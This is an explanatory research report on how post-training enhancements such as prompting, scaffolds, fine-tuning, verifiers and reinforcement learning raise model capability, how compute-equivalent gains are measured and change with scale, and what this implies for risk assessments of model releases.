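# Do post-training gains persist as base models grow, and what does that mean for the risk of releasing a model?

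## Base models, post-training and what can change after release

A large AI model is a neural network, made of many layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the network on an enormous body of general data, much of it text from the internet. An algorithm adjusts the weights slightly each time the network predicts badly. This first stage is called pretraining, and the model it produces, before any further training, is called a base model. The total number of calculations used in training is called training compute. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

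A base language model continues text. Given a question, it may answer or add five more questions, because both patterns occur on the web. Developers make it useful through post-training, which is further and usually much shorter training towards particular behaviour. The Chinese company DeepSeek uses separate names for the two stages in its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek-V3-Base is the pretrained network, and DeepSeek-V3 is the version then trained to follow instructions. The company also built DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, on DeepSeek-V3-Base. One base model can therefore support several products with quite different abilities.

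For years, most progress came from larger pretraining runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when a model is used.

### Five kinds of enhancement, and a sixth

A post-training enhancement is any technique that improves a pretrained model's performance without pretraining a new one. The term covers more than post-training, since some enhancements don't change the model's weights. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) sorted the techniques of the time into five groups that are still useful.

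Post-training can teach a model to use tools. To build WebGPT, researchers recorded about 6,200 demonstrations of people using a web browser to answer questions, then trained the language model GPT-3 further on these recordings until it could look things up and cite what it found. This training took roughly 0.01% as much compute as pretraining.

Prompting changes only the text that goes into the model. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user includes a few problems with the reasoning written out, and the model then writes its own steps before answering. This requires no training, but the longer answers can take up to ten times as much computation.

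A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop of actions so that it works as an agent. AutoGPT, an early scaffold that became popular in 2023, prompted GPT-4 to split a goal into sub-tasks, rank them, store them in memory and carry them out one after another.

Another group of techniques involves generating many solutions and choosing among them. In one experiment on mathematical word problems, a model wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and a copy of the model trained to recognise correct solutions picked the most promising one. With this method, a model with 6 billion parameters outperformed one with 175 billion that didn't use it. A variant that takes less computation is to submit the most common answer.

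The last group is better data for fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more carefully chosen collection. Standard cleaning of web text tends to strip out mathematical symbols. Minerva is the language model PaLM trained further on 118 gigabytes of scientific papers with the symbols kept in. On the two hardest benchmarks tested, Minerva with 8 billion parameters outperformed the original PaLM with 540 billion.

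Davidson and colleagues estimated a compute-equivalent gain above 5 for most of the enhancements they surveyed, meaning that the same improvement would have required more than five times the training compute. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as pretraining. The individual figures are rough because the team relied on published results and ran no experiments of its own. The low costs matter at least as much as the gains, because a great many people can afford to try such enhancements.

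Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks has no group of its own in that scheme, but it has since become central. The model attempts a task, a program checks the result, and training makes whatever led to success more likely. Mathematics and programming suit the method because results are easy to check. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from the programming software company Cursor, describes an example in which an agent removes a feature from a working codebase and the model in training has to rebuild it. The reward depends on the tests that came with the code, so nobody has to write the problem or mark the answer.

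People disagree about what post-training does. *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, published in Interconnects, argues that it mostly draws out abilities already latent in the base model. It cites the small open model OLMoE, whose average score rose from 35 to 48 after a revision that left most of its pretraining untouched. The rival view is that post-training teaches new skills. A result in the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, by Cursor's research team (2026), fits this view better. If training only made a model more consistent at what it could already do, its average result should rise while its best result over many attempts stayed flat, but in Cursor's run both rose. The dispute matters for the rest of this report because, if the base model limits what post-training can achieve, a better base model leaves more to draw out.

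### Where enhancement shades into new training

Some limit on cost seems necessary, or "enhancement" would cover any amount of training. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, by Lifland, Becker and Campos, allows a one-time cost of at most 10% of the original training cost, and an inference cost (the cost of running the finished model) of at most 100 times the original. A footnote describes these numbers as "very arbitrary", and they fit even the older techniques only loosely. The verifier that picks from 100 solutions multiplies the inference cost by about 200, but the paper still lists it as an enhancement. Minerva's fine-tuning is right at the 10% limit.

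Reinforcement learning puts more strain on the training limit. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) attributes 5,000 of 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 0.2%, to post-training. That figure may be too low, because the developers also transferred reasoning ability from their R1 models, whose own training is presumably not counted. A year later, the same company reported in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) a post-training budget of more than 10% of the pretraining cost. Before post-training, it had also trained the model on about 944 billion more tokens, or word fragments, to adapt it to a new internal mechanism. The company calls this "continued pre-training", but it is hard to say whether it should count as pretraining or post-training.

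Cursor went much further with its coding model Composer 2, which it built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said only about a quarter of the final model's compute came from the base, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). That would mean the later training used about three times as much compute as everything before it. Cursor says its own additional training accounts for 85% of the compute for the successor, Composer 2.5, which starts from the same Kimi weights.

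A run of that size does not count as an enhancement under the 10% rule. The rule is sensible for measuring how much cheap techniques add, because it keeps them separate from training runs that cost more than the model did. For judging a release, it seems better to count long reinforcement learning runs as enhancements and to state the cost next to the gain, since the cost determines how many actors could do the same. Cursor did not have to pay for the pretraining of Kimi K2.5, because Moonshot had published the weights. A risk assessment that ignored what a well-funded company could make of those weights would have missed the largest change they went through.

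Lawmakers have drawn the line elsewhere, mainly to settle who has which duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties under the EU's AI Act only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original training compute. By Robinson's figure, Composer 2 would be at nine times that cutoff. California's SB 53, in CounselStack's text, has no such cutoff. A developer adds compute for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original run when checking whether it has reached the law's compute threshold.

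### Who can improve the model

How a model leaves its developer's hands decides which enhancements are open to whom.

With hosted access, the weights stay on the developer's computers and customers send requests over the internet. Customers can write better prompts, attach tools, build scaffolds and sample as many answers as they will pay for, but they can change the weights only if the developer sells that as a service. The developer can also monitor what customers get the model to do, and can tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that developers who can do this have a duty to keep monitoring. However, outsiders can copy some of a hosted model's ability without access to its weights by training their own model on its answers, which is called distillation.

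An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and train further. Users can then enhance it in any way their resources allow, including fine-tuning that strips out safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the files. For this reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that worst-case assessments of such models include malicious fine-tuning. Some enhancements require far more resources than others. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters, and Cursor's reinforcement learning run drew on data centres in three regions. Very few organisations could repeat that run, although a hobbyist can write a scaffold for such a model using rented hardware.

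Stealing a model's weights gives the thief the same files as an open release would and, technically, the same freedom to modify them. But the community around a popular open-weight model publishes scaffolds, fine-tuned versions and advice, which malicious users can get for free. A thief who keeps the weights secret has to adapt methods designed for other models, which probably slows things down, although a state with its own data centres might not be slowed much. If the thief posts the weights online, the result is an open release that the developer did not choose. Lifland and colleagues had both situations in mind when they argued that a risk assessment should allow for later enhancements.

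### What a test misses, and what arrives later

A model can turn out to be more capable than its tests indicated for two reasons. The first is that the testers may have applied the methods of the day poorly, for example by using a clumsy prompt, a weak scaffold or too few attempts. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test shows a model doing and what it could do with the best methods available at the time of the test. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, traces the diagnosis of this gap to the testing organisations Apollo Research and METR and to the UK's AI Security Institute. The second reason is that new methods, tools or data may arrive after release and improve what the same weights can do. This further improvement is the post-release gain. Testers could in principle close the elicitation gap on the day of the test, but even careful testers could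 not observe the post-release gain then, because it depends on later developments.

Kimi K2.5 is an example of how both a different scaffold and further training can change a model's scores after release. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* lists the scores that Kimi K2.5's developer reported, the model's scores in Cursor's own scaffold, and the scores of Composer 2, which Cursor trained from Kimi K2.5. The scores are on three benchmarks. SWE-bench Multilingual tests bug fixing in several programming languages, Terminal-Bench tests tasks at a computer's command line, and CursorBench uses problems from the working sessions of Cursor's engineers.

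| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5, Cursor's scaffold | Kimi K2.5, developer's figure | Composer 2, Cursor's scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |
| CursorBench | 36.0 | none | 61.3 |

The same model scores 65.1 on SWE-bench Multilingual in Cursor's tests and 73.0 in another set-up. Part of the difference may come from Cursor's prompt, which added only a short request to solve the issue and no instruction to write or run tests. Because of this elicitation gap, anyone who relied on Cursor's score would have underestimated the model's performance by at least 7.9 points.

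Later training appears to have added 8.6 points on SWE-bench Multilingual if Composer 2 is measured from 65.1, but only 0.7 if it is measured from the score Moonshot had already achieved with the model. On Terminal-Bench, the same correction reduces the gain from 14.4 points to 10.9, which is still large. There is no outside figure to compare with the 25-point gain on CursorBench. Cursor wrote that benchmark and trained Composer 2 in the scaffold used for the test, so Composer 2 probably has some advantage on it. Cursor reports further improvement with Composer 2.5, which scored 79.8 on SWE-bench Multilingual and 69.3 on Terminal-Bench.

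A model can also score higher than its developer reports. GLM-5, another Chinese model, scored 59.6 on Terminal-Bench in Cursor's scaffold, compared with 56.2 in its developer's report. This is a small example of the principle in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* that a provider's capability test gives a lower bound on what the model can do.

### Two questions

Early hints are mixed on whether post-training gains persist as base models grow. Davidson and colleagues noted that chain-of-thought prompting usually helped larger models more, but left open how compute-equivalent gains change with scale. Lifland and colleagues mentioned a report that GPT-4 gained less from fine-tuning than the weaker GPT-3.5 did. Answering the question requires comparing the same enhancement across models of different sizes.

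The other question is how much later improvement a release decision should assume. Answering the question about scale doesn't settle this, because a released model stays fixed while the enhancements change. A new model might do unaided what last year's model could do only inside a scaffold. The scaffold would then seem to have lost its value, but it would still improve last year's model as much as before, and many people would still have copies of that model's weights. A technique that works only on very large models, on the other hand, adds nothing to a small one that is already public. Whoever approves a release has to decide how much improvement to allow for from techniques that nobody has invented yet, even if they decide to allow for none.

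## Measuring a post-training gain in units of training compute

To compare an enhancement across models, researchers need a unit for the gain, and percentage points on a benchmark make a poor one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe benchmark scores with a simple formula:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a small improvement in capability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most.

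Suppose the slope is 2 and an enhancement adds 0.5 to a model's capability. On a benchmark whose difficulty matches the model, the score rises from 50% to 73%. On a benchmark that is 2 units harder, it rises from about 2% to 5%, so the same improvement adds 23 points on the first benchmark and 3 on the second. When a benchmark is far too hard or far too easy for the model, the score hardly changes. GPT-2 and its predecessor would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is a much better model. Benchmarks also differ in the score a model can get by guessing, which is 25% on a test with four options per question, and some tests of text prediction don't use percentages.

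Davidson and colleagues proposed measuring all post-training gains by how much extra pretraining compute would have produced the same improvement. This works because more pretraining improves performance on a wide variety of tasks in a fairly regular way.

### The calculation

The answer is the compute-equivalent gain, which takes four steps to calculate.

1. Train a model with compute C and measure its performance p without the enhancement.
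2. Measure the performance p* of a model trained with the same compute C, this time with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p*.
4. Divide one by the other: the gain is C′/C.

A gain of 1 means the enhancement had no effect, and a gain below 1 means it made the model perform worse. The definition assumes that developers train every model compute-optimally, splitting the compute between a larger network and more data in whatever way gives the best performance.

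Step 3 is the difficult one, because hardly anyone will train a series of large models just to find C′. Davidson and colleagues used two shortcuts. The first applies when a published paper shows a small enhanced model beating a larger plain one. The ratio of their training compute is then a lower bound on the gain, which is why so many of the estimates begin with "more than". The second applies when a paper reports the plain model at three or more sizes. They fit a curve of score against compute and read C′ off it. The result looks exact, but C′ may lie far outside the range of models anyone has trained.

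### A worked example

The verifier mentioned earlier, which picks the best of 100 solutions, comes from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues collected about 8,500 grade-school problems, each requiring two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic, and set aside about 1,000 for testing. As a baseline, they fine-tuned GPT-3 models on worked solutions to the other 7,500 and scored one answer per test problem.

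For the enhanced system, they fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 briefly on the same problems and had it write 100 solutions to each. A program marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone. They then trained a second model of the same size, the verifier, to predict these marks. At test time, the first model wrote 100 solutions to each new problem, and the system submitted the one the verifier rated highest. The system slightly outperformed the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model.

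OpenAI had trained all the GPT-3 models on 300 billion tokens, so their training compute is proportional to their size. Davidson and colleagues put the ratio at 26, dividing 175 by 6.7, which is apparently the smaller model's more exact size in billions of parameters. Since the small model did better than the large one, the gain exceeds a factor of 26. The large model was also fine-tuned, so this is the gain over ordinary fine-tuning. It also depends on having enough training problems, since the verifier gave no benefit with only a few.

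Training the verifier takes little one-time compute. It trained on 100 solutions to each of 7,500 problems, at roughly 200 tokens per solution, which comes to 150 million tokens, or 0.05% of the 300 billion used in pretraining. The roughly 200-fold increase in inference compute comes from generating 100 solutions and then processing each one again to rate it.

The compute-equivalent gain doesn't count the computation needed to run the model. That computation grows roughly with the model's size, so 200 passes through the small model take about eight times as much as one answer from the large model. A company serving millions of customers would therefore be better off with the large model, while someone who needs only a few answers, and could never have paid for the larger training run, would choose the small model with the verifier. Cobbe and colleagues also found that accuracy fell beyond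 400 solutions per problem, probably because a longer search turns up more wrong solutions that the verifier rates highly.

### The 2023 estimates

The table shows six estimates by Davidson and colleagues. Toolformer is a small model fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. Few-shot prompting places solved examples in the prompt. LATS is a scaffold in which a model writes code, tests it, reflects on its failures and searches through a tree of alternative attempts. InstructGPT is GPT-3 fine-tuned on human demonstrations and then trained with reinforcement learning to give answers that people prefer.

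| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Inference cost, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | more than 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | about 0.1% | 1 |
| WebGPT | more than 13 on answering questions | about 0.01% | 1 |
| Few-shot prompting | more than 26 on SuperGLUE, a language test; lower elsewhere | 0 | 5 to 50 |
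| LATS | more than 10 on HumanEval, a programming test | 0 | about 80 |
| Minerva | about 5 on science, more than 67 on mathematics | about 10% | 1 |
| InstructGPT | more than 3,900 on following instructions; none on many language tests | about 0.3% | 1 |

Across the whole survey, most gains exceeded 5 and some exceeded 20.

Two of the table's figures for added compute look too low. Lifland and colleagues recounted the model calls in LATS and arrived at 168 times the original inference compute, which the developers of LATS confirmed. For Minerva, the table pairs the 10% of extra training compute for the 540-billion-parameter version with the gain of 67 for the 8-billion-parameter version. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) report training the smaller version on a further 164 billion tokens. PaLM's pretraining had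 used 780 billion tokens, so the extra training took about 21% as much compute as the pretraining.

The estimated gain for LATS depends heavily on which GPT-4 score is used as the baseline. GPT-3.5 with LATS solved 86.9% of the HumanEval problems, and Davidson and colleagues compared it with plain GPT-4. Lifland and colleagues found four published scores for plain GPT-4, ranging from 67% to 87%. GPT-3.5 with LATS would not have beaten the highest of these. The factor of 10 is a guess at how much more compute GPT-4 took to train than GPT-3.5, since the exact amounts aren't public.

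Fine-tuning also doesn't always take as little compute as it once did. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, but later stages can now take a significant amount. DeepSeek's budget of more than 10% and Cursor's much larger runs are examples.

### Where the measure goes wrong

The largest gain in the survey is equivalent to increasing training compute 1,200,000 times, an estimate that comes from a fitted curve. It is for Minerva with majority voting on MATH, a benchmark of middle-school and high-school mathematics problems. The 8-billion-parameter Minerva scored 25.4% when it submitted its most common answer. Plain PaLM scored 1.5% with 8 billion parameters, 4.4% with 62 billion and 8.8% with 540 billion, so each tenfold increase in compute added about 4 points. At that rate,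 closing the 24-point gap between the two 8-billion-parameter models takes six tenfold increases, or about a million times the compute.

On the grade-school problems, the same enhancement again raised the same small model's score by 24 points, from 4.1% to 28.4%. But scaling up PaLM without the enhancement raised its score there from 4.1% to 56.5%, and the fitted gain is only 6. Almost all of the difference between 6 and 1,200,000 therefore comes from how little extra pretraining helped on MATH. A gain of 1,200,000 also implies a training run about 18,000 times as large as the largest PaLM's. Davidson and colleagues call some of these estimates implausibly high and doubt the straight line they fitted. Their doubt is probably justified, because PaLM was near the bottom of the S-shaped curve on MATH, where progress is slow before it speeds up.

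Cobbe and colleagues made a similar extrapolation, which they called naive, and estimated that fine-tuning alone would need a model with 10^16 parameters to solve 80% of their problems. Two years later, *TinyGSM* (2023) reported that fine-tuning on synthetic problems raised a small model, with 1.3 billion parameters, from 44.6% to 68.2%, and that adding a verifier brought the score above 80%. Dividing the extrapolated size by the actual size would give a gain in the millions. But GPT-3.5 had written the synthetic problems and solutions, so the small models benefited from the training of a much larger one. Lifland and colleagues point out that the gain could even be infinite on benchmarks where larger models do worse.

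The ratio is undefined for agent tasks that require tools. A model without tools can't send an email or run an experiment however long its developer trains it, so C′ doesn't exist. Lifland and colleagues expect that even a far more advanced model without internet access would struggle to beat GPT-4 with access at tasks on the web. Davidson and colleagues therefore gave no figure for many scaffolds, and suggested comparing one scaffold with another. They did give a figure for HumanEval, because a model without tools can at least attempt to write a short program. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, goes further and lists reinforcement learning among changes that are "not really quantifiable as 'efficiency'". That is right for tasks that the base model can't begin, but it seems too strong for tasks that the model can already do sometimes.

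Even on ordinary benchmarks, the large model in the comparison may be weaker than its training compute would allow. Current scaling rules increase training data in proportion to parameters, but all the GPT-3 models were trained on 300 billion tokens. That is about 45 tokens per parameter for the small model in the worked example and fewer than 2 for the large one. A large model with a better balance of parameters and data would have been harder to beat, so the gain of 26 is probably too high. PaLM has the same imbalance, and Davidson and colleagues found a much lower gain from chain-of-thought prompting when they repeated their estimate with models that were probably better balanced.

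Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, calculated how much compute developers save by moving from the older rule, which favoured larger models, to the current one. The saving is less than tenfold across much of the range of compute in use today. Their calculation is for text prediction, but if benchmark scores behave similarly, a correction of this kind could eliminate a fivefold gain and would leave a good part of a 130-fold gain.

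Comparisons between model families have another bias, since the models also differ in architecture and data. Toolformer is one of two such cases among 13 estimates. It builds on the open model GPT-J, and Davidson and colleagues compared it with GPT-3, which took 20 times as much compute to train. But GPT-J came out about a year after GPT-3, and training methods had improved in the meantime. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an estimate that the pretraining compute needed for a given capability fell about threefold a year from 2012 to 2023. One year at that rate would reduce Toolformer's gain from 20 times to about 7 times. For 2023 to 2025, the post estimates a fall of 16 to 60 times a year. Some of that fall comes from post-training, but a comparison between this year's small model and last year's large one could easily show a gain of 20 times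 that has little to do with the enhancement under study.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, had the same difficulty with mixture-of-experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each token. Comparing DeepSeek-V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 suggested a gain of about 11, but an experiment that matched computation per token gave about 7, which they considered more reliable.

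Researchers also tend to report the benchmarks on which their method does well, and they are more likely to include a comparison with a larger plain model if their own model beats it. Davidson and colleagues then kept the highest gain they could find on each benchmark, unless they had a specific reason to reject it. Toolformer's gain was more than 20 on mathematics but 7 on another set of questions, and it did not improve at translation even though it had a translation tool. A system that looks up similar passages while predicting text had a gain of 43 on one collection and almost none on two others. Lifland and colleagues say the training data contained text very similar to the collection on which it did well.

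InstructGPT's figure of 3,900 has two weaknesses of its own. It is based on people's preferences among answers, which the reinforcement learning had trained the model to satisfy. It is also the product of a gain above 30 and another above 130, which is valid only if the two combine without loss. When Lifland and colleagues guessed the gain on an average task, they reduced InstructGPT's to 30, WebGPT's to 8 and the look-up system's to 2. They describe these adjustments as ad hoc, but they were surely right to lower the figures.

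### What survives

The direct comparisons, in which a small model with an enhancement beats a much larger one from the same family, are the most reliable because they don't depend on a fitted curve. The resulting lower bound on the gain may be several times too high if the large model was trained on too little data, and it applies only to the benchmark used. Even so, Davidson and colleagues' general conclusion seems reasonable for the tasks on which people tested these methods: cheap enhancements often helped as much as a severalfold increase in pretraining compute, and sometimes as much as a tenfold increase or more. Gains estimated from a fitted curve are usable within the range of models that somebody has trained, but estimates far beyond that range, such as the 1,200,000-fold gain for Minerva, are best ignored.

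Controlled experiments would give firmer numbers, but so far researchers have used them mostly to measure gains from pretraining methods, and those gains were modest. Gundlach and colleagues changed one component at a time in small networks and found that most changes gave a gain below 2. Sanderson and colleagues reached 3.5 with several changes together. These techniques differ from the ones in the table, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is a reason to suspect that figures assembled from published papers tend to be too high.

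Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applies the measure to a newer method, training a model to reason at length before it answers. An S-shaped curve fitted to OpenAI's earlier models puts o1's gain over GPT-4o at about 9 times the training compute on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions. Estimates on two mathematics benchmarks were also around 10 times. For Anthropic's Claude models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, and about half of the gain came from longer thinking when the model was in use, which made its output 10 to 20 times longer. The article acknowledges weaknesses in the analysis, including uncertainty about which non-reasoning model each reasoning model was built on.

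Researchers disagree about how much such inference costs matter in the long run. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning improves models mainly by letting them make good use of longer answers, so the expense recurs with every use. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls quickly. For a risk assessment, it is safest to report the inference cost next to the gain, since a method too expensive for a commercial product may still be affordable for a single attack.

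Lifland and colleagues came to think that the measure "has serious flaws" and tentatively recommended that future work focus mostly on raw performance, especially over long periods. This is good advice for release decisions, because a regulator needs to know whether an enhanced model can complete a dangerous task, and how often. Minerva still failed three-quarters of the problems despite its alarming-sounding gain of 1,200,000.

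A common scale is still useful for comparing enhancements, and the formula at the start of this section provides one that doesn't depend on compute. Ho and colleagues fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. GPT-4o scores 1.77 on this scale, and o1 at its high setting scores 2.28. The best models improved by about 0.55 a year, so the difference between the two equals roughly eleven months of progress at the frontier. However, the scale reduces each model to a single number. An enhancement that helped only with chemistry would barely change that number, even if that improvement were dangerous.

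## What it means for a gain to persist as models grow

Researchers may find that an enhancement helps both a small model and a much larger one, and still disagree about whether the gain persisted. This is because the number of points gained can shrink while the compute-equivalent gain stays the same or grows.

Let a plain model's score depend on its training compute C as follows:

score = σ(log10(C / C₀))

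σ is the S-shaped curve from the previous section, and C₀ is the compute at which the model scores 50%. The quantity in the outer brackets is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 1 to it. On these assumptions, a model needs about 160 times C₀ to score 90% and about 39,000 times C₀ to score 99%.

Now suppose an enhancement adds 0.7 to the log-odds of every model. A model without the enhancement would need about 5 times (10^0.7) as much compute to improve by the same amount. The compute-equivalent gain is therefore about 5 at every model size, but the points gained vary a lot.

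| Plain score | Enhanced score | Points gained |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1 |
| 10% | 18% | 8 |
| 50% | 67% | 17 |
| 90% | 95% | 5 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 |

The enhancement doubles the odds of success at every model size, but measured only in percentage points, it would seem to become more useful as models grow and then almost useless. When the success rate is already near 100%, doubling the odds roughly halves the failures, which matters for long tasks. If an agent has to get 50 steps right in a row, a success rate of 99% per step gives it a 61% chance of finishing, and 99.5% gives it 78%.

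### Two definitions that can disagree

So far the plain and enhanced curves have been parallel, but there is no particular reason why they should be. Let the enhanced model's log-odds be

0.7 + m × log10(C / C₀)

where m is the slope. If m is above 1, extra compute helps enhanced models more than plain ones, and if m is below 1, it helps them less. Davidson and colleagues point out that when a gain varies with scale, the compute-equivalent gain has two equally valid definitions, which give different values.

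The definition used so far starts from an enhanced model with compute C and asks how much compute a plain model would need to match it. Write x for log10(C / C₀). The plain model has to reach log-odds of 0.7 + mx, and since a plain model's log-odds are simply the logarithm of its compute relative to C₀, that is also the logarithm of the compute it needs. Subtracting x leaves the gain:

log10(extra compute needed without the enhancement) = 0.7 + (m − 1)x

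The alternative starts from a plain model with compute C and asks how little compute an enhanced model would need to match it. The enhanced model has to reach log-odds of x, which it does when the logarithm of its own relative compute is (x − 0.7) / m. Subtracting this from x gives

log10(compute saved with the enhancement) = (0.7 + (m − 1)x) / m

The table compares three slopes at C₀ and at 100 times C₀.

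| Slope of the enhanced curve | Compute | Points gained | Extra compute needed | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | C₀ | 17 | 5 times | 8.6 times |
| 0.75 | 100 × C₀ | 2 | 1.6 times | 1.8 times |
| 1 | C₀ | 17 | 5 times | 5 times |
| 1 | 100 × C₀ | 6 | 5 times | 5 times |
| 1.25 | C₀ | 17 | 5 times | 3.6 times |
| 1.25 | 100 × C₀ | 8 | 16 times | 9 times |

With a slope of 1.25, the points gained fall by half while the extra compute needed triples. Someone could therefore use the same data to argue either that the enhancement was fading or that it was growing rapidly.

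On a graph of score against compute, both definitions measure the horizontal distance between the plain model's curve and the enhanced model's curve. The extra compute needed is the distance at the enhanced model's score, and the compute saved is the distance at the plain model's lower score. When the curves spread apart, the two distances differ.

Which measure to use should depend on the decision. The extra compute needed suits someone deciding whether to release a particular model, because the amount of compute is fixed and they want to know how large a plain model the enhanced one could come to resemble. The compute saved suits someone worried about how little compute a newcomer would need to reach a known dangerous ability.

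Under the formulas, an enhancement can also make models worse. With a slope of 1.25, the two curves cross at about 1/630 of C₀, and the enhancement makes models worse below that size. With a slope of 0.75, they cross at about 630 times C₀, and it makes models worse above that size.

A gain can also grow because plain models have stopped improving, even though the enhancement may be no better than before. If plain models get stuck at 80% because the remaining tasks require a tool, no amount of extra compute will let them match an enhanced model at 85%, so the extra compute needed is infinite. The compute saved stays finite, but it rises tenfold each time a developer uses ten times more compute on the plain model without improving its score.

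### How scale dependence can look like steady progress

The most careful measurements of how gains vary with scale concern pretraining methods. Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain as a function of training compute, f(C), instead of a single number. A model trained with the new method and compute C / f(C) matches one trained with the old method and compute C, so f(C) is the factor by which the new method reduces the compute needed.

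Their main experiment compares two network designs. The LSTM, a standard design for language before 2017, reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. The Transformer, which can use all earlier tokens directly, replaced it and underlies today's large language models. The team trained LSTMs of up to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers of up to 29 million on the same web text, and tuned the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) for each design. They measured the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token, and subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the error no model can avoid.

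The remaining loss fell in proportion to C^−0.093 for Transformers and C^−0.067 for LSTMs. On the fitted curves, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a remaining loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Extrapolating the curves to the compute that developers were using in 2017 gives a factor of about 77. The exponents imply that this factor nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute.

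Most later refinements behaved differently. When the team reverted four of them at once, including a change to how the Transformer tracks word order, the exponent barely moved, from −0.093 to −0.089. Together, the refinements saved a factor of only 1.33, which was roughly constant across the range of sizes.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to 2023 levels of compute, added an estimate from the literature for mixture-of-experts, and arrived at a total saving of 3,360 times relative to an LSTM. Switching from LSTMs to early Transformers accounts for a factor of 352, and balancing parameters and data better accounts for another factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, and both save more at the large scales that developers now use.

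As a result, a laboratory can appear to improve its methods without inventing anything. For example, it might train the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, with about four times as much compute each time. Its methods would appear to improve by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against ordinary Transformers, over which the team assumed a constant twofold saving. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses figures from the first version of the paper to show how much this could matter. Between 2017 and 2025, the saving grew to 21,400 times along the actual path of rising compute, but only to 155 times with compute held at 10^18 calculations.

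These totals are less reliable than the comparison between the designs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that the experiments stop at about 10^18 calculations, and at even fewer for LSTMs, while the conclusions extend to 10^23. Gundlach and colleagues' sensitivity test supports the objection. Making the difference between the exponents 25% smaller or larger changes the total from 3,360 to as little as 485 or as much as 35,860, even with the curves fixed to match the measured results at 10^16. A better-tuned LSTM might also have scaled better. The constant factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts is doubtful too, since Forethought cites two studies in which that saving grows with compute, reaching 7 times in one and 20 times in the other. These problems don't undermine the logic of the example, which requires only one gain that grows with scale.

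Other pretraining gains shrink. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and Ma (2025) compared ten optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training. The best alternatives were 1.4 times as fast as the usual choice on models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Filtering web text may even become harmful as compute grows. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) estimates the point in training at which a larger pool of web text overtakes RefinedWeb, a filtered collection. According to Forethought's summary, filtering helps when compute is scarce, but with enough compute it is best not to filter. Some of the crossing points are extrapolated, and for some runs with 80-million-parameter models the fitted curves never cross.

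The gains from pretraining methods can grow, hold steady, shrink or reverse as models grow, so they give no reason to expect all post-training enhancements to behave the same way. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning on checkable tasks likely benefits from scale, but says nobody has measured a clean relationship between compute and the size of the gain.

### Larger models, newer models and larger budgets

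Claims about "better models" often mix up three comparisons. One, which the curves above describe, is between models of different sizes in the same family, trained on similar data by similar methods. Even within a family, size may not be the only difference. The larger PaLM models, for example, were also trained on less text per parameter.

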